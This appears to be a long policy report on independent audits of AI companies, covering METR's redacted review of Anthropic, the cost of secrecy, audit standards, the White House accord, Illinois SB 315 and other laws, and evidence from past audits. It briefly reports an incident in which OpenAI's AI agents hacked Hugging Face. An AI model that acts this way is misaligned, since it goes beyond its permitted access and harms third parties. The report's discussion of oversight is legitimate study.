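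Anthropic's stated reason is a much weaker reason to refuse the second request than the first. A published report could help rival developers, but members of Parliament do not train AI models. The company could still worry about leaks, or about other legislatures asking for the same. The committee would also need expert help to interpret evidence that puzzled METR's and Anthropic's researchers. These are better reasons for setting conditions than for refusing outright. For example, a few members and a technical adviser could read the report without taking copies.

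Anthropic's agreement with METR should not reassure the committee much either. When a company accepts a finding that clearly harms it, outsiders can take the finding more seriously. But a finding that research is moving twice as fast may alarm regulators and also please investors, so it is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred.

Some American commentators want Congress to force Anthropic to produce the evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed a subpoena, and Mowshowitz supported the idea. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all.

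### Reasons to keep evidence secret

Anthropic had explained its general policy in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Evaluators must have expertise in advanced models, own no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

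#### Trade secrets

Companies can argue for protecting trade secrets on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. If AI research is speeding up dangerously, a report that explained how could help other developers speed up too. This argument is strong for methods but weaker for measurements. If Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, knowing that would give a rival little to copy unless the rival also knew which change in training caused it. Figures for how a company divides its computing power fall in between, because they show which lines of research it thinks are promising. Outsiders can't tell how many of Anthropic's redactions concern methods and how many concern measurements that would mainly embarrass the company or help its critics.

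#### Security flaws and spoiled tests

An auditor who finds a way around a model's safeguards should not publish it while it still works. This reason for secrecy normally ends when the company fixes the flaw.

Test questions lose their value if developers train models on them, deliberately or by accident. If a model can work out the answers to half the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 60% instead of 50%, and nobody who sees only the score will know why. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) describes how this problem weakened trust in open tests. It also warns that private evaluators bring financial incentives, conflicts of interest and biases, even when they act in good faith. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent developers from training on them, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's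 work.

#### Frank answers from staff

Employees may say less to an auditor if they expect their managers or the newspapers to read their answers. METR interviewed only about fifteen people, so colleagues could probably work out who had made a remark even without a name. An auditor can reduce this risk by reporting how many people held a view instead of quoting them, but the report then loses some of the detail that made the interviews useful.

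#### Leaks from the auditor

Everyone who sees the evidence, including the auditor, could leak it. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

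The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking a document within a year, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten readers and about 39% with fifty. A company can reasonably object to fifty readers and still have little reason to object to three.

### What secrecy costs

Cotra gives three reasons to publish more. AI companies need to know in detail how their competitors manage risks so that they can try the same methods on their own systems. Private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult, so companies learn from each other mainly through published reports. Scientists outside the companies need the evidence to help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else but gain much less than the companies from faster progress, so they would probably strike a different balance between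 speed and safety. Published evidence also lets people see how thorough an evaluator's work was, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

Cotra also doubts that verification is the most urgent task, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. Outside investigators could do more good by producing new evidence, as scientists do, than by checking statements such as "our risk is low". On this view, a redaction does more damage than in a financial audit, because investigators have no settled methods to rely on and other researchers need the evidence to develop them.

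Even strong supporters of openness accept some limits. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published an appendix on methods with its report, but not its prompts or code. Cotra still considers the report fairly close to the ideal, because a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as METR could.

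### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

Several arrangements would let more people see the evidence, or test the auditor's reading of it, without making it public. The second column of the table rates each one on the five degrees of openness from the start of the report, from 1 (only the company can check) to 5 (anyone can).

| Arrangement | Degree | Whom it helps most | Who must still rely on trust |
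|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled redactions | 2 | Readers who want to know how much is missing | Everyone except the company and the auditor |
| Several auditors with the same evidence | 2, with a second opinion | Readers who doubt one auditor's judgment | Anyone who thinks the company withheld evidence from all of them |
| Secret tests with published results | 2 | Customers who want to compare models | Anyone who doubts that the test is a good one |
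| Full report to a regulator | 2, or 3 if the regulator also reads the auditor's working papers | The regulator | Customers, rivals and the public |
| Cleared readers | 3, or 4 if the people at risk choose the readers | Legislatures, large customers and other states | Independent scientists and the public |
| Delayed release | 2 at first, 5 later | Researchers | Anyone who has to decide now |

#### Several auditors

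Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and it is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. If each studies a different subject, none will check another's conclusions. Two teams could check each other by reading the same evidence separately, which would help most where the evidence is ambiguous. If each team has a 20% chance of misreading it, and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 4% chance that both will misread it. The teams would also have to publish any disagreement instead of negotiating a joint statement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

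#### Secret tests with published results

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and publish the results but not the questions. It compares this to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because a strong rating helps them. The comparison is imperfect because designing a car for a known crash test usually makes it safer, whereas a model built by a developer who knows the questions may only have memorised the answers.

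#### Regulators and cleared readers

A regulator can read a full audit report without helping the developer's competitors. But the report includes only the evidence the auditor selected, which is why the American inspectors who went to China insisted on seeing complete working papers.

Cleared readers are named people who may see the evidence under an obligation to keep it secret. Byrne's second letter asks for something close to this. Who chose the readers would matter a great deal, because if Anthropic did, the committee would have to trust Anthropic's choice as well as METR's judgment. An adviser chosen by the committee would work for the people who bear the risk. A voluntary system leaves the choice with the company. In September, a month before it announced METR's new access, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry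 (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

People cleared to read the evidence cannot show others what they saw. If the committee read it and disagreed with METR, the public would have two conflicting opinions and no way to check which was right. The committee could at least say whether the redactions had removed methods that a rival could copy, or mostly measurements. Some techniques aim to let outsiders check a claim without seeing the evidence, but they work better for precise claims than for an expert's reading of ambiguous data.

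#### Delayed release

Many secrets lose their value over time. A training method that would save a rival six months is worth little once the rival has found it independently, and a company can publish a test it no longer uses. Before the work starts, the company and the auditor could agree on a date for releasing the unredacted report, so that the company cannot keep postponing it if the results are bad. The company could also publish a hash of the report straight away, so that any later change to the text could be detected.

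A delayed report would be of much use to policymakers only if the delay were short. If Anthropic's models really are improving at twice the old rate, a report published a year late would miss about as much progress as two years used to bring. Parliament could use it to judge whether METR had been right, but not to decide what to do about Anthropic's current models.

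## Which standards and laws call for outside audits of AI, and who may read the result?

METR's assessment of Anthropic was voluntary, so the company could decide what to remove from the report and whom to refuse. A law can take those decisions away from the company, and a standard can at least settle them before the audit begins. Illinois has passed the first American law that requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors, and six companies have promised the White House to hire theirs by the end of 2026. Several organisations have published standards that those auditors could follow.

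### What an open standard can do

A standard is open if anyone can read it, implement it and test against it, and no single vendor controls it. The hash function SHA-256 is an example. The US government publishes the specification for free, any programmer can write a version, and anyone can compare its output with published examples.

Standards for auditing AI are less open than that. ISO and IEC write theirs through committees of national standards bodies, so no single vendor controls them, but readers have to buy a copy. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is free to read but belongs to one company. Testing whether a company manages its risks well is also much harder than testing whether a program produces the right hash.

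The main argument for open standards is that they let different auditors reach comparable results. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 30% of attempts, and two honest auditors each test it ten times. One fails the model if any attempt succeeds, so the model has a 97% chance of failing. The other fails it only if more than half the attempts succeed, so the model has a 95% chance of passing. A bank that reads one of these reports learns more about the auditor's rule than about the model. If both auditors used the same published rule, the bank could compare their reports, and the company being audited couldn't choose an auditor for its easier rule.

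Committees often take years to agree on a standard, while AI systems change within months. Companies can also game a published test, and standards can reward paperwork, because checking that a company has a risk policy is easier than checking that the policy works.

These objections are strongest against standards that set specific tests and pass marks. A standard that covers the auditor's access, conflicts of interest and reporting would go out of date more slowly, and a company would gain nothing by training a model on it. But the two auditors in the example could still have reached opposite results under such a standard.

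### What the main standards certify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers a company's AI management system, the policies, roles and routines it uses to control its AI systems. The company must assess the risks of those systems and their effects on people, choose controls, run internal audits and correct problems. It may leave out a control on the standard's list if it explains why. An outside body can then certify the management system.

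For the cyberattack claim, a certificate would show that the company has a procedure for deciding which dangers to test for and who acts on the results, but not that the model passed or that the tests were good. Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and METR still found in 2026 that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The two are compatible because the certificate covers procedures, while METR was judging the evidence.

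ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including how competent their audit teams must be. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to approve.

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's access, independence and transparency. Without it, evaluators such as METR have to negotiate these terms with each company. AEF-1 does not certify a company or a model. The forum's members would benefit from wider access, but they know from experience which restrictions spoil a test.

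AIUC-1 belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for AI agents. This gives AIUC a reason to keep the standard strict, but also a reason to make it easy to meet, since AIUC earns more if more companies become certified and buy insurance.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a service provider's controls over areas such as security. Testers retest the AI agents every quarter, which partly addresses the complaint that standards lag behind the technology. Companies commonly show SOC 2 reports to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a customer such as a bank can read about the auditor's tests without the company publishing them. AI developers could share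 safety audits in the same way.

Some proposals would add runtime evidence, meaning signed records that an AI system produces about its safeguards while it operates. These proposals include OVERT and several individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Anyone can submit a draft, and the task force does not endorse a draft by accepting the submission. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Anyone considering such a proposal should check whether its authors sell the software that would produce the records.

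### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

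Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside "auditor or evaluator" will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

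The accord did not include dates, so the companies and the administration agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

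The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors would presumably apply. The companies will write those standards themselves and could choose ones they already meet.

The auditor's task may also have changed. In a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", whereas under the accord the auditor assesses the company's own monitoring. An auditor who monitors the models day to day becomes one of the safeguards, so someone else has to judge whether the safeguards work. The statement may just be loosely worded, but the companies should specify the auditor's task in their contracts.

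Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and still keep its promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. A company could probably also meet the December deadline by naming an evaluator it already works with.

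The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers gives the government, customers or the public a right to read it.

### The audit law in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The audit rule covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Whether the law applies therefore depends partly on the company's own count of those operations.

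From 2028, each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published under the Act. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any important deviations, assess the company's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The Act does not limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, or expressly ban the auditor from selling the company other services, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

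#### Compliance is not the same as safety

The auditor checks whether the company complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, such as how it identifies dangerous abilities and protects unreleased models from theft. The Act does not limit how dangerous a model may be, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

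But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section therefore has to compare the company's public claims with its private evidence, which may be the most valuable part of the audit.

#### Who may read the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The copy that officials can request under the Act is also subject to the company's redactions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the company as giving "the audit report" to the state, which could wrongly suggest that officials get the full text.

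Another provision exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general could perhaps demand one in a lawsuit, but the audit rules do not require the company to hand it over.

In Illinois, a company may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The company will write this notice itself, whereas METR wrote the notice about Anthropic's redactions. Nobody has to check the redactions before the report comes out, but the next year's auditor could check whether they were justified, because the rule on redactions is in the section that auditors examine.

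The company may also stop the auditor from taking notes or from copying or keeping documents. This reduces the risk of leaks but could prevent anyone from reviewing the auditor's work later. Accountants have to keep a file for such reviews, and the Act requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards. An auditor could perhaps comply with both the company's restrictions and those standards by keeping the file on the company's premises.

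#### Penalties and objections

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a forbidden statement can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for any company the audit rule covers, and roughly the cost of an AAL-2 audit. The Act does not set a fine for an auditor who files a false report.

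Publicity and lawsuits may worry companies more than the fines. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. Companies have more reason to keep damaging findings out of writing when a report can be used against them.

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, opposed the bill, arguing that there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or settled methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. It warned that companies could be fined for failing to do the impossible, and that the audits would become "theater". It asked legislators to remove the audit rule or first study whether such audits are feasible. Some of its testimony attacked a ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but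 the bill passed without that ban.

The argument about standards is better but overstated. Accountants already have general standards for checking claims that are not about money, and an auditor can use ordinary methods to check whether a company followed its own written rules. But auditors lack an accepted way to show that those rules keep the risk low.

NetChoice is probably right that qualified auditors will be scarce. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates in the short term, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no formal audit experience or may not be independent enough. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the necessary skills before 2028.

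### New York and California

Neither New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, nor California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires an audit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack requires the same kind of summary. A developer that used no outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so.

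Both laws can still indirectly require an outside evaluation. If a company's published framework promises one and the company doesn't carry it out, both states can fine it for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), and the New York fines match those in Illinois. Companies may therefore be careful not to promise too much.

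New York State Senate bill *S. 10373*, which Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would add a yearly check by a "third party verifier". The developer would still choose the verifier, but more people could learn its findings. State officials could inspect the unredacted report on request, and the verifier, not the company, would publish the summary. The full report would be exempt from public-records requests.

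The verifier would also have to report whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings. METR did something similar when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Under the bill, such a comparison would no longer depend on the company's permission.

From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a different kind of licensing, in which the state would approve private organisations to certify AI models. An early version would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would encourage developers to take part voluntarily, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them.

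### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers that sign agree to have qualified outside evaluators test those models. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for developers that searched for a suitable evaluator but could not find one. The second exception addresses the shortage that NetChoice complained about, but it could also let developers avoid outside tests by making a half-hearted search.

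The developer sends a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, along with any reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality duties allow. The public gets at most a summary of the developer's own report. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The laws in Illinois and New York do not give state officials a similar power.

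A developer that operates in both Europe and Illinois will need evidence for both sets of rules. *AI Audits*, a memo that compares the Code with American state bills, discusses using the EU model report, with its outside evaluations and security reviews, as the main file for both the Code and the state rules. This would save scarce auditors from repeating work, but an error in the shared file would mislead several regulators at once. Illinois lets developers comply through equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require comparable audits. The White House accord would not qualify, because it is voluntary and does not require such audits.

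| Rule | Outside audit? | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sees the full report? | What does the public see? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised | Company | Not stated, presumably the company | The company's board committee | Nothing guaranteed | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Company | Company | Company and auditor | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
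| New York RAISE Act | No | – | – | – | Extent of outside evaluation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | No | – | – | – | Extent of outside evaluation | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation, with exceptions, for companies that sign | Company | Not stated, presumably the company | EU AI Office, within confidentiality limits | At most a summary of the company's report | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
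| New York S. 10373 (bill) | Yearly | Company, from an accredited list after 2028 | Company | Company, verifier and, on request, the state | Verifier's summary | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

In every row with an audit, the company picks the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Illinois and the New York bill forbid paying for a particular result, but a company can still reward a friendly auditor by hiring it again the next year.

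Vietnam requires high-risk AI systems to undergo audits and independent testing before release and after significant changes, according to Cooley.

### Who would check the auditors?

#### Accreditation

Accreditation is the most developed option. National bodies already accredit ISO certifiers and review one another under international agreements. Under New York's bill, accreditation would depend on a verifier's expertise in both corporate compliance and AI safety, and on its ability to deal with conflicts of interest. The state could withdraw accreditation and could require a verifier's staff to wait before taking jobs with AI developers.

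Desai supports accreditation where appropriate, along with published methods and independent review of auditors' work. Accreditation is a good way to keep out unqualified firms, but accreditors mainly examine a firm's skills and procedures, not whether a particular report is true. In Gujarat, for example, certified auditors still filed false reports.

Strict entry rules would also reduce the already small number of auditors. They might favour large professional firms with long compliance manuals over small nonprofits that are better at finding dangerous abilities. Letting organisations qualify jointly would help, because one could supply the audit experience and the other the technical skill.

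#### An inspection board

A board like the PCAOB would read the evidence behind finished audits. Such reviews seem to have improved the work of foreign auditors. Reviewing audits might be easier for AI than for accounting in one respect, because only a handful of developers are likely to need these audits at first. A board could therefore review every audit instead of a sample.

The small number of audited companies makes it harder to publish the results. Even if a board left out the clients' names, as the PCAOB does, readers could often guess which of the six was involved. A board for AI would have to name companies or reveal very little. It would also compete with auditors and AI companies for the same experts. In Illinois, legislators would probably have to limit the companies' power to stop auditors from keeping notes, or the board might find little to inspect.

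#### A standards board

Someone also has to write the standards that auditors follow. The Illinois General Assembly required auditors to follow generally accepted standards but didn't name anyone to write them for AI. Before 2002, American accountants wrote their own standards for auditing listed companies, through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Congress gave that job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), largely because Congress no longer trusted the profession to regulate itself.

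For AI, accountants know more about evidence and independence, and evaluators know more about drawing out a model's hidden abilities. The companies know their own systems best and have agreed under the accord to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but they would benefit from standards that are easy to satisfy. A board that included insurers, customers and state officials would represent the people who lose money or are less safe if an audit is wrong, though it would probably take longer to agree.

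Illinois auditors need standards to work from by January 2028. If no board has produced accepted ones by then, the first few auditors will probably set them by example, and others will have to learn from the redacted reports.

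## Have audits of AI systems changed anything?

Illinois will start requiring audits in 2028, and the companies that signed the White House accord have only recently agreed on when to hire auditors, so nobody can yet measure what those audits achieve. But outsiders have examined other AI systems since at least 2017, sometimes without the company's permission and sometimes because a law required it.

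An audit has changed something if the system or the company's conduct is different afterwards from what it would have been without the audit. This comparison is very important for AI because AI systems often improve quickly without any audit. Suppose an audited system's error rate falls from 30% to 10% in a year, while similar unaudited systems fall from 30% to 15%. The audit probably accounts for only 5 of the 20 percentage points. The Gujarat researchers could make this comparison with some confidence because they had chosen at random which plants came under the new system. None of the AI audits below used random assignment.

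Some effects of audits are almost impossible to observe. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, which itself audits AI models, suggests that a company may take more care simply because it expects an audit. If that care prevents an error, the auditor has nothing to find and no correction to record. Apollo Research also argued that auditors' recommendations are sure to improve safety only if they are backed by a regulator's authority. The evidence for that claim from audits since then is mixed.

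### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best evidence that an AI audit changed a product comes from *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018. They tested commercial software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin type. They bought ordinary access to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, so they didn't need anyone's permission.

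All three products had error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women. A company that looked only at its overall accuracy could easily have missed this gap.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year as *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not examined.

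| Company | Error rate on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions by the time of the second. Their average error rate on darker-skinned women fell from 30% to about 7.5%. The two companies added in the second audit averaged 27%, close to the first three companies' original rate.

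Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so those two might also have been improving, from a worse start. But they could hardly have improved as much. To match the others' 22.5-point drop in error rate, they would have had to start at about 49%, roughly the error rate of a coin toss. A more serious doubt is that nobody chose the audited companies at random. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ may have been about to fix the problem anyway, though it would be quite a coincidence if all three were and neither Amazon nor Kairos was.

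Publicity probably explains much of the effect. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication, so each had time to respond and knew that newspapers would soon compare it with its rivals by name. IBM released a new version the same month the study appeared. The fix was also fairly cheap, since a company could collect more varied photographs and retrain its software without giving up a product or a customer.

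In June 2020 IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law governing it. The audits had given critics of the technology good evidence, but the companies made these decisions within weeks of the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed, so it is impossible to say how much the audits contributed.

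### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City tried to make bias audits routine with Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. Employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by race and sex. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women to the next stage, the women's impact ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. American employment lawyers traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the law only requires an employer to publish the ratio, not to fix or stop using a tool that scores 0.7.

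In *Code & conduct* (2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves could find only about 20 employers in the city that had published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it, meaning roughly that the tool's output is the main reason for the decision. An employer can decide that its recruiters still have the final say and so it has nothing to audit. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

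In Milgrom's model of disclosure, customers assume the worst about a company that stays silent. In New York, silence has several innocent explanations, so an employer with a bad result loses little by saying nothing. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could be because most hiring tools there treat people fairly, or because employers with worse results kept quiet.

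#### Why so little happened

Groves concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a system of audits that made hiring fairer. One reason was that publishing the results put less pressure on employers than the law's supporters expected. An applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 can do little except apply elsewhere. People who need a job are in a weaker position than Microsoft's customers, who could buy a rival's product.

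The scope also shrank while the city was drafting the rules. An interviewee from a company that prepares employers for these audits blamed heavy lobbying by large employment companies. The duty to commission an audit moved from the software's makers to the employers that use it, and auditors then had trouble getting the data they needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors could also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they said so.

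In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found problems even in audits that followed the rules, including unreliable data and untested demographic groups. They work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in broader requirements. But audits under a law that covers only race and sex clearly don't measure how a tool treats older or disabled applicants.

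The law did give auditors a standard test, and some told Groves that clients had adopted wider safeguards they might not have adopted otherwise. This evidence is weak because it comes from people who sell audits, though they also see their clients' practices at first hand. The interviewee who blamed the lobbying thought that a first law is usually bad but has to come before better ones.

#### What the state's auditors found

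The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Fines go up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of unlawful use could in theory cost an employer more than $500,000. That would deter many employers if they expected the department to catch them.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. This was in effect a back-check of the regulator, like the colleges' second readings in Gujarat. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled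 complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. Applicants rejected by a tool often don't know that the employer used one, because the employers most likely to break the law are also the ones that post no notice.

The department has changed in 2026, partly because the city has a new mayor. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn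 that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

If lawyers now tell employers to take stock of their tools, the Comptroller's audit and the new commissioner have probably changed some behaviour already. The number of employers that publish audits would be a better measure. Someone could repeat Wright and colleagues' search, and a large rise from the 18 of 391 employers they found publishing audits would be hard to explain without better enforcement. Even then, researchers would need data on who gets hired to know whether applicants were better off.

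### Large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act backs its audits with far more power. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors examine the AI systems that recommend posts, as well as matters such as advertising records and the handling of complaints.

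The Act deals with several weaknesses of the New York law:

- The European Commission decides which platforms it covers, so a platform cannot quietly decide that it is exempt.
- The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.
- If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that says how it will carry them out, or why it will not.
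- The platform must publish the audit and its own reply. It may remove confidential material from the public versions, but the Commission and a national regulator get the complete ones, with reasons for each removal.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

The platforms published the first audits in late 2024, and many of them received a negative overall opinion. A single failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform can meet most of its obligations and still receive one. For example, a platform with 50 obligations and an independent 97% chance of meeting each would have a 78% chance of a negative opinion. Readers have to go through the individual findings to learn much, and different audit firms may have judged similar conduct differently.

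The platforms' replies are a rare public record of what companies say they will change after an audit, and the next year's auditor can check whether they did. But a list of promised changes doesn't measure their effect. Some changes may only be better paperwork, and a platform may have planned others before the audit. There is also no obvious comparison group, because every platform above the threshold is audited every year. Researchers could compare platforms just above 45 million users with those just below, as the study of Chilean public bodies did with its own threshold, but few platforms are close enough to 45 million.

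The audits do not seem to have started the Commission's best-known case under the Act. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million over its misleading blue check marks, its advertising records and its refusal to give researchers data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits became public. The audit could have added evidence later, but the Commission had its own investigators and could demand documents itself.

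### Fixes after tests of advanced models

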